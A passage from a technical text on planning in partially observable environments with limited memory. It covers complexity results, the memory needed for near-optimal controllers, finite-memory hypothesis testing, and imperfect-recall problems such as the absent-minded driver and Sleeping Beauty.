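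The table lists the complexity of the exact problems. Memory limits are polynomial in the input size unless the table gives another limit.

| Problem | Policies allowed | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | Any policy | PSPACE-complete |
| Finite horizon | Deterministic or time-dependent controllers | NP-complete |
| Infinite horizon, discounted | Any policy | Undecidable |
| Infinite horizon, discounted | Deterministic controllers | NP-complete |
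| Infinite horizon, discounted | Deterministic controllers, with constant bounds on memory and observations | P |
| Infinite horizon, discounted | Randomised memoryless policies | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Infinite horizon, discounted, no observations | One action, repeated forever | P |
| Infinite horizon, discounted, no observations | One distribution over actions, repeated forever | NP-hard, at least as hard as square-root sums, in PSPACE |
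| Reaching a goal with at least a given probability | Randomised controllers | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Reaching a goal with more than a given probability | Randomised controllers | NP-hard, in ∃ℝ |
| Reaching a goal with at least a given probability | Randomised controllers, with constant bounds on memory, actions and observations | P |
| Reaching a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 | Randomised controllers with constant memory | NP-complete |
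| Worst of $n$ blind environments, finite horizon | Time-dependent controllers with at least $n$ memory states | NP-complete |
| Worst of $n$ blind environments, finite horizon | Time-dependent controllers with at least $\alpha n$ memory states, for a fixed $\alpha<1$ | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Worst of $n$ environments with observations, finite horizon | Time-dependent controllers with at least $n$ memory states | ∃ℝ-complete |

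## How much memory a good policy needs

The best controller with ten memory states might earn much less than the Bayes-optimal policy. Finite-state controllers can come arbitrarily close to the optimum for both discounted and long-run average reward. But the number of memory states required can be enormous for discounted reward, and for long-run average reward no algorithm can compute an upper bound on it.

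### Why exact optimality can take unlimited memory

The technician with cheap tests needed only five memory states because an A reading and a B reading cancel exactly. Suppose instead that the test reads "A" with probability 0.8 when the fault is A and 0.3 when it is B. An A reading then multiplies the odds in favour of fault A by $8/3$, and a B reading multiplies them by $2/7$. The odds never return to an earlier value, because $m$ A readings and $n$ B readings would cancel only if $(8/3)^m=(7/2)^n$, which requires $2^{3m+n}=3^m7^n$ and is impossible once any reading has been taken.

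If delay costs little, infinitely many of these odds lie in the range where the technician should keep testing. For any two of them, however close, some further series of readings pushes one past the repair threshold but not the other. The optimal rule must therefore distinguish infinitely many histories of readings, which no finite-state machine can do.

Chatterjee and Hu (2021), in *Learning with Limited Memory*, prove that this is typical for an agent that must decide between two hypotheses and discounts the future. The two exceptions are when some signal settles the question outright, and when the logarithms of the signals' likelihood ratios are rational multiples of each other, as they were for the original test.

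### Discounted reward

A suboptimal agent may still lose very little value. When rewards are between 0 and 1, those from step $H$ onwards contribute at most $\gamma^H$ to the normalised value, which is the earlier bound of $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$ multiplied by $1-\gamma$.

Let $\pi_H$ be a policy that earns as much as possible in the first $H$ steps and then acts arbitrarily. The Bayes-optimal policy earns no more than $\pi_H$ in those steps and at most $\gamma^H$ afterwards. So $\pi_H$ earns at most $\gamma^H$ less than the Bayes-optimal policy.

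For $\gamma=0.9$ and a loss of 1%, $H=44$ is enough, since $0.9^{44}\approx0.0097$. A controller can carry out $\pi_H$ by using one memory state for each sequence of past observations. With two possible observations, the full tree of these sequences has

$$1+2+4+\cdots+2^{43}=2^{44}-1\approx1.8\times10^{13}$$

nodes. Finite memory therefore always suffices for near-optimal discounted reward, but a guarantee of this size is useless in practice. A register of 44 bits could hold the current memory state. The problem is the table of rules, which needs entries for all 18 trillion states.

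Keeping the loss to $\varepsilon$ takes about $(1/\varepsilon)^{c}$ memory states, where $c=\ln|Z|/\ln(1/\gamma)$. With two observations and $\gamma=0.9$, $c$ is about 6.6, so halving the loss multiplies the memory by almost 100. With $\gamma=0.99$, keeping the loss to 1% takes 459 steps and about $10^{138}$ memory states.

Many problems need far less memory. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) describe an endless row of cells where one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of $-1$ and sends it back to the start. The right action changes at cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with ever wider gaps, so the optimal sequence of actions never becomes periodic. For $\gamma=0.9$, the best deterministic memoryless policy has a normalised value of 0.40, compared with 1 for the optimal policy. An agent can act optimally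 by counting its steps. With 51 memory states, one for each of the first 51 steps, it loses less than 1% of the optimal value, even if every later reward is $-1$.

Other problems really do need exponentially many memory states. Suppose an agent watches 40 random bits go by and then has to repeat them in order. The environment secretly stores one of the bits, chosen at random in advance, and pays 1 if the agent repeats that bit correctly. Fewer than 10,000 hidden states are enough to build this environment. An agent with $k$ memory states carries at most $\log_2k$ bits of information out of the first phase, so the fraction $p$ that it repeats correctly must satisfy

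$$-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\log_2k}{40}.$$

The agent needs more than 100 billion memory states to earn 99% of the maximum, but the optimal policy is trivial to program. A large controller can have a short description. The number of memory states measures how much the agent must remember, not how hard it is to work out what to do.

### Long-run average reward

Truncation doesn't work for average reward, but Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, prove that for every finite POMDP, starting belief and $\varepsilon>0$, some deterministic finite-state controller comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average. If the agent observes nothing, it can get this close with a sequence of actions that eventually repeats.

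No algorithm can compute an upper bound on the size of this controller from the POMDP and $\varepsilon$. If one could, it could also list every deterministic controller up to that size, calculate each one's average reward from its Markov chain, and take the best. The best reward would approximate the optimal value, but Madani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always approximate it. So the required memory grows faster than any computable function of the problem's size.

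If the optimal value is above a threshold by some margin, a search through ever larger controllers eventually finds one that proves it. If the value is below the threshold, the search runs forever, and the planner can never conclude that no better controller exists. The approximation problem is complete for the recursively enumerable problems, those whose yes-answers a program can eventually confirm.

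The proof starts from a policy that may use unlimited memory. By an earlier theorem of Xavier Venel and Bruno Ziliotto, the agent can get close to a certain kind of belief in a finite initial phase. From such a belief, some optimal policy's average reward settles to a number that depends only on the hidden state when that policy starts. Chatterjee and colleagues group the hidden states by this number. For each group the agent might have started in, it then records which hidden states are possible now. With $n$ hidden states, there are at most $(n+1)^n$ such records.

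The agent then divides time into long blocks. At the start of each block, it looks up a stored history that gives the same record, and throughout the block it acts as the original policy would after that history. It has to remember only the record and what has happened in the current block. Since the number of records has a simple limit, the length of the initial phase or of the blocks must be the uncomputable part.

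The grouping is necessary. Suppose the hidden state switches between two values at every step. The agent starts out 75% sure of the starting value and earns 1 whenever it names the current value. If it records only which values are possible, its record is always "both", so it names the same value every time and earns an average of $\frac12$. If it also records which starting value each possibility came from, it can alternate its answers and earn an average of $\frac34$.

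Remembering only the most recent steps isn't always enough either. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a five-state POMDP where the first signal determines how the agent should act from then on, but arbitrarily long stretches of later experience can look the same whatever that signal was. The optimal average reward is $\frac56$, but an agent that remembers only a fixed number of recent steps earns at most $\frac12$, however large that number is. Remembering a few recent steps can work when observations are informative enough.

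Finite memory can fail completely for goals other than average reward. Suppose an agent is waiting for a device to charge. The device charges with probability $\frac12$ at each step, but the agent can't see whether it has. Firing the device when it is charged is a success and empties it, while firing it when it is uncharged destroys it. The agent wants to succeed infinitely often.

A finite-state controller that keeps firing has some fixed minimum chance of destroying the device each time, so it is certain to destroy it eventually. An agent with unlimited memory can wait 10 steps before firing, then 11, then 12, and so on, which gives it a probability above 0.998 of never destroying the device. Its successes become ever rarer, however, so if each one earned a reward of 1, the long-run average reward would be 0, and a finite-state agent could do just as well by never firing. Chatterjee and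 colleagues cite more extreme examples with parity objectives, where a policy with unlimited memory succeeds with probability 1 and every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0.

### Two coins and $m$ memory states

For one simple learning problem, an exact formula gives how much limited memory reduces an agent's reward. A coin's probability of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, and both are equally likely at the start. The agent watches repeated flips and guesses after each one which probability is correct. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1 and the agent gets no feedback, its long-run average reward is 1 minus its error rate. With unlimited memory, it can count heads and tails, and its error rate goes to zero.

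Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest error rate for an agent with $m$ memory states that follows the same rules at every step. It guesses from its memory state alone, after updating it with the latest flip. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest likelihood ratio that a single observation can have, divided by the smallest. With equal priors, the lowest long-run error is

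$$P^*(m)=\frac{1}{1+\Lambda^{(m-1)/2}}.$$

Heads is 1.5 times as likely with the first coin as with the second, and tails is two-thirds as likely. So $\Lambda=2.25$, and the formula becomes $1/(1+1.5^{m-1})$.

| Memory states | Lowest long-run error | Error of a plain counter | Flips that give an agent with unlimited memory the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.165 | 0.275 | 23 |
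| 9 | 0.038 | 0.142 | about 75 |

So an agent with nine memory states that watches the coin forever is about as reliable as one that counts 75 flips and stops.

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, a survey by Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), sets out the proof, which compares how much time the machine spends in each memory state with the two coins. Let $\lambda_i$ be the fraction of time it spends in state $i$ with the first coin, divided by the fraction with the second, and let the states be numbered in increasing order of $\lambda_i$. In the long run, with either coin, the machine moves up from states numbered $i$ or lower to states numbered $i+1$ or higher as often as it moves back down. Replacing the second coin with the first multiplies the rate of these upward moves by at most $1.5\lambda_i$ and the rate of the downward moves by at least $\frac23\lambda_{i+1}$. The two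 rates must stay equal, so $\lambda_{i+1}\le2.25\,\lambda_i$.

With $m$ states, the largest ratio is therefore at most $2.25^{m-1}$ times the smallest. If the machine errs with probability $\alpha$ on the first coin and $\beta$ on the second, then $\alpha\ge\lambda_1(1-\beta)$ and $\beta\ge(1-\alpha)/\lambda_m$. Multiplying these gives

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)}\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_m}\ \ge\ 2.25^{-(m-1)}.$$

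The average error is smallest when $\alpha=\beta$, which gives the formula.

With unequal priors, a small memory can be no help. If the first coin has prior probability 0.9, an agent with fewer than four memory states can do no better than always guessing the first coin, which is wrong 10% of the time. A fourth memory state lowers the error only to 9.9%.

### The machine that approaches the limit

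A simple counter moves up one state for heads and down one for tails, and stays put if it is already at the end of its range. It guesses the first coin in the upper half of its range and the second in the lower half. When the coin is the first one, the counter spends 1.5 times as long in each state as in the state below, so with five states it spends more than a quarter of its time in states that give the wrong guess or a toss-up.

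Hellman and Cover improve on this by making the two end states hard to leave. At the top, tails moves the machine down only with a small probability $\delta$, and at the bottom, heads moves it up with the same probability. The machine then spends almost all its time at the two ends, and $1.5^{m-1}$ times as long at the correct end as at the wrong one. With $m=5$ memory states and $\delta=0.01$, its error is 0.167, close to the limit of 0.165.

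Making $\delta$ smaller always reduces the error, but if $\delta$ were 0, the machine would stay forever at whichever end it reached first. If it started in the middle of five states, that would be the wrong end with probability 0.31. So no machine attains the limit, though a small enough $\delta$ brings the error as close to it as desired.

This accuracy takes a long time to reach. A five-state machine with $\delta=0.01$ that starts at the wrong end takes about 400 flips on average to reach the right end. For an agent with $\gamma=0.9$, rewards that far ahead count for almost nothing, so the formula describes only very patient agents.

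### What randomisation and a clock are worth

The sticky ends need randomised transitions. In a deterministic machine, the coin flip alone determines which state follows the current one, so no transition is rarer than the less likely side of the coin. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2020) use this in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* to show that some memory state must be fairly common with both coins, which leads to errors whatever the agent guesses there. If one coin has bias 0.4 and the other's bias approaches 1, each extra memory state reduces a deterministic machine's error by a factor of at most about 2.5, while for randomised machines the factor grows without limit.

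Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, prove that for any number of memory states, there are problems where every deterministic machine of that size does almost no better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. Suppose a machine must decide whether an alarm sounds on average once in a million steps or once in a trillion. A two-state machine can switch to "frequent" when the alarm sounds and, at each quiet step, return to "rare" with probability one in a billion. It is wrong about 0.1% of the time in either case. A deterministic machine with a hundred states either loses its record of the alarm within a hundred quiet steps or keeps it until the next alarm, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

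The advantage of randomisation is much smaller for a fixed problem. Hellman (1972) shows in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that, however large the memory, a deterministic rule with some constant number of extra bits outperforms the best randomised rule. One extra bit is enough for the coins with biases 0.6 and 0.4, because a deterministic counter with $2(m-1)$ states has exactly the error that a randomised machine with $m$ states can only approach. For $m = 9$, the counter needs 16 states.

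Randomisation can also replace memory when the agent has to stop and act. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and each signal has a 50% chance of revealing the answer if the first is true but never reveals it if the second is. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9999$. An agent with one memory state can respond to each signal that doesn't reveal the answer by choosing the second hypothesis with probability 0.01 and waiting otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.990, compared with 0.984 for a deterministic agent with five memory states, 0.992 for one with six, and about 0.999 for an agent with unlimited memory. Chatterjee and Hu prove that in problems like this, a single memory state with the right randomisation comes arbitrarily close to the unrestricted optimum as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

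How the agent uses its memory matters as well. Berg and colleagues compare several deterministic ways of testing a coin with $S$ memory states. An agent that stores each flip can hold only $\log_2S$ of them, and its error falls as a power of $S$. An agent that counts the heads in a fixed number of flips does better, but it must also count the flips to know when to stop, so it can handle only about $\sqrt S$ of them. If the agent instead waits for a long run of heads or tails, its error falls exponentially in $S$. This is because such runs are rare but strong evidence, and remembering the length of the current run takes few states.

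All these results assume that the agent must use its own memory to keep track of time. The limit disappears if the agent has an external clock. Thomas Cover showed in 1969 that a time-dependent controller with four memory states can bring its long-run error to zero, and Jack Koplowitz later reduced the number of states to three. In Cover's scheme, the agent remembers its current guess and whether the current run is still unbroken. It alternates between looking for runs of heads and runs of tails, and changes its guess only if it sees a complete run.

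The required run length grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. For the coins above, one can choose the lengths so that the right kind of run occurs infinitely often and the wrong kind only finitely often, so the agent is wrong only finitely many times. The clock needs unlimited memory, so Berg and colleagues count it as part of the agent's memory in their survey.

### When extra memory helps

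The best achievable value never falls when an agent gets more memory, but it may rise in a few large steps. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena and colleagues found that the best memoryless policy for McCallum's maze earns 7.63 and the best policy with two memory states earns 11.27, which more memory states do not improve.

Extra memory states do, however, make the search heuristics from the previous section more likely to find an optimal policy. In this maze, local search succeeded in 34% of runs with two memory states, 57% with three and 63% with four. Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse policy to avoid getting stuck, succeeded in 72%, 87% and 90% of runs.

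Lusena and colleagues describe this effect as consistent across all their problems and three search methods, but their table contains exceptions. On the maze, the genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates a population of policies, succeeded in 36% of runs with two memory states and 32% with four. On a small problem called 1D, its success rate fell from 78% with two memory states to 24% with ten.

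An optimal controller may also leave extra memory unused. Chatterjee and Hu study agents whose two signals are almost equally strong. The Bayes-optimal rule then needs unlimited memory, but the best finite controller treats the signals as equally strong and lets each one cancel one of the other kind. This rule remains the best for somewhat larger controllers, until the agent has enough memory to make use of the small difference in strength.

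### Which pasts an agent can merge

To build a small controller, a planner has to decide which histories the agent may treat alike. Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which an agent can plan on a compressed memory as if it were the state of an ordinary MDP and still get an optimal policy. Together with the agent's next action, the memory must determine the expected reward and the probabilities of its own next value. The belief always meets these conditions, and so does the technician's lead of A readings over B readings.

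*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) defines when two histories look the same to an agent with limited memory. Two observation histories of equal length are equivalent if every controller in a given family would face the same probabilities of future observations after either one. The family might be, for example, all time-dependent controllers with at most $k$ memory states. Merging equivalent histories gives the unique smallest model of the environment for that family. This model plays the same role as the smallest machine for a given behaviour, except that only controllers in the family are used to tell histories apart.

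If the reward depends only on what the agent observes and does, the smaller model exactly preserves the value of every time-dependent controller in the family. It may not if the reward depends on the hidden state. Suppose a screen shows once which of two levers will give a reward, then stays blank, and the agent never sees its reward. Future observations are the same after either message, so the model merges the two histories and averages their hidden states. It then predicts that pulling the lever named on the screen gives a reward only half the time, although it always does.

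When rewards depend on the hidden state, Nixon proves only an approximate guarantee. If merged histories differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in their predictions, the value of a controller changes by at most $L\,T\,\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the horizon and $L$ measures how strongly rewards can differ between histories with similar predictions. Nixon calls this bound vacuous for Tiger, a standard test problem where the agent listens at two doors and then opens one. The reward is 10 for the correct door and −100 for the wrong one, and the bound handles rewards that depend on this kind of hidden fact badly.

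Nixon doesn't claim a polynomial-time method for building the exact model. The larger experiments merge histories using only deterministic controllers that follow the same rules at every step. This family makes fewer distinctions than the theorem's time-dependent controllers, so the resulting model can merge histories that those controllers could tell apart. On small problems, one can measure the difference and use it to bound the lost value, but the larger experiments have no such bound.

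## What a restricted agent loses in coherence

Limiting an agent's memory lowers the reward it can earn and also changes the properties of its best policy. An unrestricted Bayes-optimal policy never needs to randomise, and the plan that is best at the start remains best at every later step. The best policy with limited memory may lack both properties.

### Why the best unrestricted plan stays the best

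An unrestricted policy has a separate entry for every history, so a planner can change what the agent does after one history without affecting any other. Suppose a policy reaches history $h$ with probability $P(h)$, and some other way of continuing from $h$ would earn $\Delta$ more on average. Switching to it only after $h$ raises the policy's expected reward by $P(h)\Delta$. If the policy is optimal, no such improvement exists.

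An optimal policy continues optimally after every history it can reach. This is Bellman's principle of optimality, and it is why dynamic programming can work one step at a time. It also means that an agent that stopped halfway, updated its beliefs and planned again would have no reason to abandon its original plan.

An agent with limited memory must treat some different histories alike. Suppose a light shows red with probability 0.9 and green otherwise. One step later the light is off, and the agent earns 1 for naming the colour it showed. An agent without memory gives the same answer after both colours, so its best rule is to answer "red", which earns 0.9 on average. But whenever the light shows green, this rule is certain to fail and "answer green" would be certain to succeed, so the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best from that point on.

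The agent can't act on this fact. To base its next answer on the colour it sees now, it would have to remember one bit until the next step, and it has no memory.

### The absent-minded driver

The best rule for the light is deterministic, but in a problem Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described in 1997, the best rule is randomized. A motorway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches one can't remember whether she has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit earns 0, leaving at the second earns 4, and driving past both earns 1.

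The driver is a controller with one memory state and one observation, so her policy is a single number, the probability $p$ of continuing at an exit. Her expected reward is

$$f(p)=(1-p)\cdot0+p(1-p)\cdot4+p^2\cdot1=4p-3p^2.$$

The slope, $4-6p$, is zero at $p=\frac23$, where the expected reward is $\frac43$. Always continuing earns 1 and always leaving earns 0, so the best deterministic rule earns a quarter less than the best randomised one. With a second memory state, the driver could count exits and earn 4.

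For unrestricted policies, randomising can't help because a randomised policy amounts to a lottery over deterministic ones. That argument doesn't apply to the driver, because she makes a new random choice at each exit. She sometimes continues at the first and leaves at the second, which no deterministic rule without memory can do. If she instead tossed a coin once before setting off and applied the result at both exits, she would earn at most 1.

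Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, argue that such problems matter in practice for AI agents. One of their examples is a recommendation system running on many phones that have no contact with each other during the day. Under a deterministic rule, every user would see the same content and the designers would learn very little, so the copies should randomise.

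### What the driver should believe and do at an exit

Piccione and Rubinstein used the driver to argue that a plan can be optimal in advance and still look wrong when the time comes to act. Suppose that she sets out with $p=\frac23$. Over many trips she reaches the first exit every time and the second on two-thirds of trips, so $\frac35$ of the exits she sees are first exits. If she now considers a new probability $q$ for this exit and any later one, her expected reward is

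$$\tfrac35(4q-3q^2)+\tfrac25(4-3q).$$

The driver's expected payoff is largest at $q=\frac13$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 if she keeps to the plan. She seems to have a reason to change her mind, although she knew all along that she would reach an exit. Yet a driver who always used $\frac13$ would earn only 1 per trip.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that a driver at one exit controls only what she does there. She should take her behaviour at the other exit as given. If her plan is $p$, the current exit is the first one with probability $1/(1+p)$, and the two actions are worth

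$$\text{continue: }\ \frac{(4-3p)+p}{1+p},\qquad \text{leave: }\ \frac{4p}{1+p}.$$

The difference is $(4-6p)/(1+p)$, which is zero at $p=\frac23$. Both actions are then worth 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. The numerator is the slope of $f$, which is why the plan that was best in advance passes this test.

If the driver could not randomise, no plan would pass this test. A driver who always continues is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. A driver who always leaves knows that she is at the first exit, and continuing once would earn her 4.

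The two calculations differ in whether changing the driver's choice at one exit also changes the choice at the other. Causal decision theory counts only a choice's effects, so it holds the choice at the other exit fixed. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence of what the same driver does in an identical situation, so it changes both choices together.

A second disagreement, best known from the Sleeping Beauty problem, concerns the driver's beliefs. Experimenters toss a coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. "Thirders" hold that on waking she should assign heads probability $\frac13$, since a third of all wakings follow heads. "Halvers" say $\frac12$, since the coin lands heads in half of all runs of the experiment.

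Tewolde and colleagues use general versions of both rules, which they trace to Piccione and Rubinstein. Generalised thirding gives each exit a probability proportional to how often the driver visits it. Generalised double halving gives each complete trip its ordinary probability, given at least one visit, and splits that probability evenly among the trip's visits. With $p=\frac23$, the probability of being at the first exit is $\frac35$ under thirding and $\frac23$ under double halving.

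Combining the two decision theories with the two belief rules gives four ways to reconsider a plan. The table lists the plan a driver would keep under each, if her beliefs always match the probability she is considering.

| Decision theory | Belief rule | Probability of continuing | Expected reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Thirding | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Evidential | Double halving | 0.667 | 1.333 |
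| Evidential | Thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Causal | Double halving | 0.743 | 1.316 |

The first two combinations agree with the best plan made in advance. Evidential theory with thirding gives too much weight to trips that reach both exits, because thirding counts such a trip once for each exit and evidential theory credits the whole trip to the choice each time. Causal theory with double halving gives these trips too little weight, because it credits each visit separately but gives no extra weight to a trip with two visits. The apparent conflict between planning and acting therefore comes from a mismatched combination, and the driver can avoid it without more memory.

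### Why value recursions fail

The driver's beliefs at an exit depend on her own policy. The same kind of dependence means that an agent with limited memory can't plan by the usual dynamic programming with memory states in place of beliefs. The reward for an action depends on the hidden state, and how likely each hidden state is in a given memory state depends on how the agent behaves elsewhere.

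Sinha and Mahajan point out that planning for a restricted agent is a decentralised control problem, even though there is only one decision-maker. The agent at each step is like a separate team member who can't tell the others everything it knows.

Q-learning, a standard method based on the same recursion, estimates the value of each action from experience and then chooses the action with the highest estimate. Sinha and Mahajan report that Q-learning on memory states still converges under standard conditions, but the result depends on how the agent explored.

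Suppose the driver explores by continuing half the time, so that two-thirds of the exits she sees are first exits. Leaving earns 4 at a third of the exits, so its estimated value is $\frac43$. Continuing leads to another exit two-thirds of the time and to a reward of 1 otherwise, so its estimate is

$$\tfrac23\times\tfrac43+\tfrac13\times1=\tfrac{11}{9}.$$

The driver concludes that she should always leave, and earns 0 on every trip. If she explores by continuing less than a third of the time, she concludes that she should always continue, and earns 1. No exploration policy leads her to $\frac43$, because the method looks for a single best action.

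Sinha and Mahajan describe a recursion that does work for time-dependent controllers, in which a designer chooses the agent's rules but sees nothing during the run. The designer's "state" is the joint probability distribution of the hidden state and the memory state, and the designer's "action" is the agent's entire rule for the next step.

Time-dependent controllers never need to randomise, so a driver with a clock can continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which earns 4. But the clock restores Bellman's principle only for the designer. In the light example, answering "red" is still the best plan for a designer who hasn't seen the light, but not for an agent that has just seen green.

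### Planning as polynomial optimisation

Game theorists call a set of situations that a player can't tell apart an information set. For a finite-state controller, each combination of memory state and observation is one. If $x_{I,a}$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in information set $I$, the expected reward is

$$U(x)=\sum_{z} u(z)\,c_z\prod_{(I,a)\text{ on }z}x_{I,a},$$

where $z$ ranges over complete runs, $u(z)$ is a run's reward and $c_z$ is the product of the chance probabilities along it. If a run visits an information set twice, the same unknowns appear twice in the product. The driver's $4p-3p^2$ is the simplest interesting case.

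Planning therefore means maximizing a polynomial. Tewolde and colleagues also show that any polynomial can arise in this way. For example, let $x$, $y$ and $w$ be the probabilities of three actions in one information set, and suppose a fair coin chooses between two branches. In one branch, the agent earns 2 only if it chooses the first action twice and then the second. In the other, it loses 6 only if it chooses the first action and then the third. Its expected payoff is $x^2y-3xw$.

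The best plan in advance is a global maximum of the polynomial. A plan that survives evidential reconsideration with double halving is one that the agent can't improve by changing its probabilities in only one information set. A plan that survives causal reconsideration with thirding is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, meaning no small permitted change raises the expected reward to first order. The best plan in advance always survives both kinds of reconsideration, and any plan that survives the evidential kind also survives the causal kind.

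A game from Tewolde and colleagues shows how far apart these standards can be. The agent chooses left, right or stop in the first information set, and X or Y in the second. It earns 5 for choosing left, then right, then X, with the first two choices both made in the first information set. It earns 1 for choosing right immediately and then Y. Every other sequence earns 0, so the expected reward is $5lrx+ry$, where each letter is the probability of the corresponding action.

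- The best plan goes left or right with probability $\frac12$ each and then chooses X, which earns 1.25.
- Going right and then choosing Y earns 1 and passes the evidential test, since improving on it would take changes in both information sets at once.
- Stopping at once, with a plan to choose X if the second choice ever comes up, earns 0. It passes the causal test, because no single departure from the plan can ever earn 5.

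The last plan isn't even a local maximum. Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from stopping to an even mixture of left and right gains $\frac54\varepsilon^2$. This gain has no first-order term, so the causal test doesn't detect it.

### How hard each standard is to meet

In these problems the input lists the whole tree of possible runs, so an agent that remembers everything can find an optimal plan in polynomial time, as Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992. The hardness results below therefore all depend on the agent forgetting.

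Finding the best plan in advance is NP-hard, and the exact value problem is ∃ℝ-complete, as it is for randomised controllers. Tewolde and colleagues also show that there is no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme unless NP equals ZPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve without error in expected polynomial time. Such a scheme would run in time polynomial in both the input size and $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error as a fraction of the range of possible values. The result holds even if the agent acts only twice, both times in the same information set.

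This result alone doesn't exclude a fast algorithm that is always within one per cent. Such algorithms exist for a single information set and a fixed number of visits, but not for many information sets, unless P = NP. One construction in the paper is a short version of the clause example, in which a forgetful agent sets only the three variables of the selected clause and sees only their names. Håstad's theorem therefore also rules out a fast algorithm that guarantees an error of at most 0.12 here, unless P = NP.

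Finding a plan that passes the evidential test is hard to approximate in the same sense as in the first result. If there is only one information set, any plan that passes the test is also the plan that is best in advance, so an efficient method for finding one would solve the original problem.

The causal test is probably easier to satisfy. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a plan that passes it, up to a very small error, is hard for the class CLS (continuous local search). Every problem in this class has a solution, and an algorithm can search for it by moving uphill on a smooth function, but this may take exponentially many steps. Problems in CLS can't be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers doubt. The CLS-hardness result holds even if no run visits the same information set twice, in which case the causal and evidential tests coincide.

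The problem is known to be in CLS, and therefore CLS-complete, only for games with an easily computed lower bound on how often the agent visits any information set that it visits at all. The absent-minded driver and variants of Sleeping Beauty have such a bound. Games without one are difficult because the slope of the polynomial equals an action's expected reward multiplied by how often the agent visits the information set. If the agent reaches an information set once in a billion runs, a serious mistake there barely changes the slope.

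Gradient ascent can realistically find a plan that passes the causal test, but passing guarantees little about reward. It is NP-hard to decide whether some plan that passes earns at least a given reward, because the best plan that passes is also the best plan the agent could choose in advance.

### When a restricted optimum looks Bayesian

Bellman's principle also matters to an observer interpreting an agent's behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, ask when one can treat a system as if it had beliefs and a goal. They consider only its outward behaviour, on tasks where the goal is to succeed at least once. If the behaviour is optimal for some environment, an observer may interpret the agent as believing it is in that environment. For this interpretation to remain valid over time, the behaviour must stay optimal as the observer updates the attributed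 belief by Bayes' rule.

A policy that is optimal among all policies always meets this condition, provided the observer updates on the agent's action, its observation and the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded. The observer must assume this, even though the agent never sees whether it has succeeded, because the agent's later actions matter only if it hasn't.

Suppose each step brings success with probability $\frac34$, provided the agent has always chosen action 0 before the first success and action 1 after it. Always choosing 0 is optimal, since later successes don't count. But an observer who updated on the first action and observation alone would think a success had probably occurred. Under that belief, always choosing 1 from then on would succeed with probability $\frac{15}{16}$, compared with $\frac{13}{16}$ for always choosing 0. The observer can avoid the problem, and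 still use ordinary Bayesian updating, by attributing to the agent a slightly different environment in which nothing after the first success counts as another one.

McGregor and colleagues prove that the interpretation holds for a restricted class of policies if the class is closed under splicing. This means that for any two policies in the class that could both have produced the same history, the class also contains the policy that acts like the first but switches to the second after that history. The argument for Bellman's principle relied on the same property. The class of deterministic policies has it, but the class of controllers with a fixed number of memory states does not if there is more than one action to choose from, because remembering whether to switch can take an extra state.

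The absent-minded driver illustrates the failure. An observer who sees her pass the first exit knows she should take the second, which would earn 4. Her rule earns only 2 on average from there, while other one-state rules that could also have taken her past the first exit would earn almost 4.

Randomisation isn't essential to this failure, and McGregor and colleagues give an example that works for any number $n$ of memory states. The environment shows a number from 1 to $n$ at each step, and the agent must repeat it at the next step. Copying perfectly takes all $n$ states. But the agent must open with a special action that is never a copy, so no $n$-state controller can both open correctly and copy every number reliably. After the opening, the best controller for the whole task is no longer the best available. A controller that copies almost perfectly, and produces the special action only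 with a tiny probability, could have produced the same opening and would do better from then on.

Closure under splicing is sufficient for a class of policies to support the Bayesian interpretation, but not necessary. McGregor and colleagues assert, without a formal proof, that the class of policies allowed at most one random choice in any run also does, although it isn't closed under splicing.

A restricted optimum can still have a Bayesian interpretation in some other environment. McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic policy is the unique optimum, among all policies, for an environment that offers repeated chances of success until the agent first deviates from that policy. That environment may be unrelated to the task the designer had in mind. The restriction can rule out the interpretation in which the agent believes it faces its actual task and updates accordingly.

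### Is the restricted optimum the right standard?

Arguably, none of this makes a limited agent irrational. The driver can't tell the exits apart, so she can't use advice that depends on which exit she has reached. Of the rules she can follow, continuing with probability $\frac23$ has the highest expected payoff, and if she reasons causally with the matching beliefs, she has no reason to depart from it. If she insisted on a deterministic rule because unrestricted agents don't need to randomise, her expected payoff would be lower. In these examples, the agent loses coherence as a result of using a small memory well.

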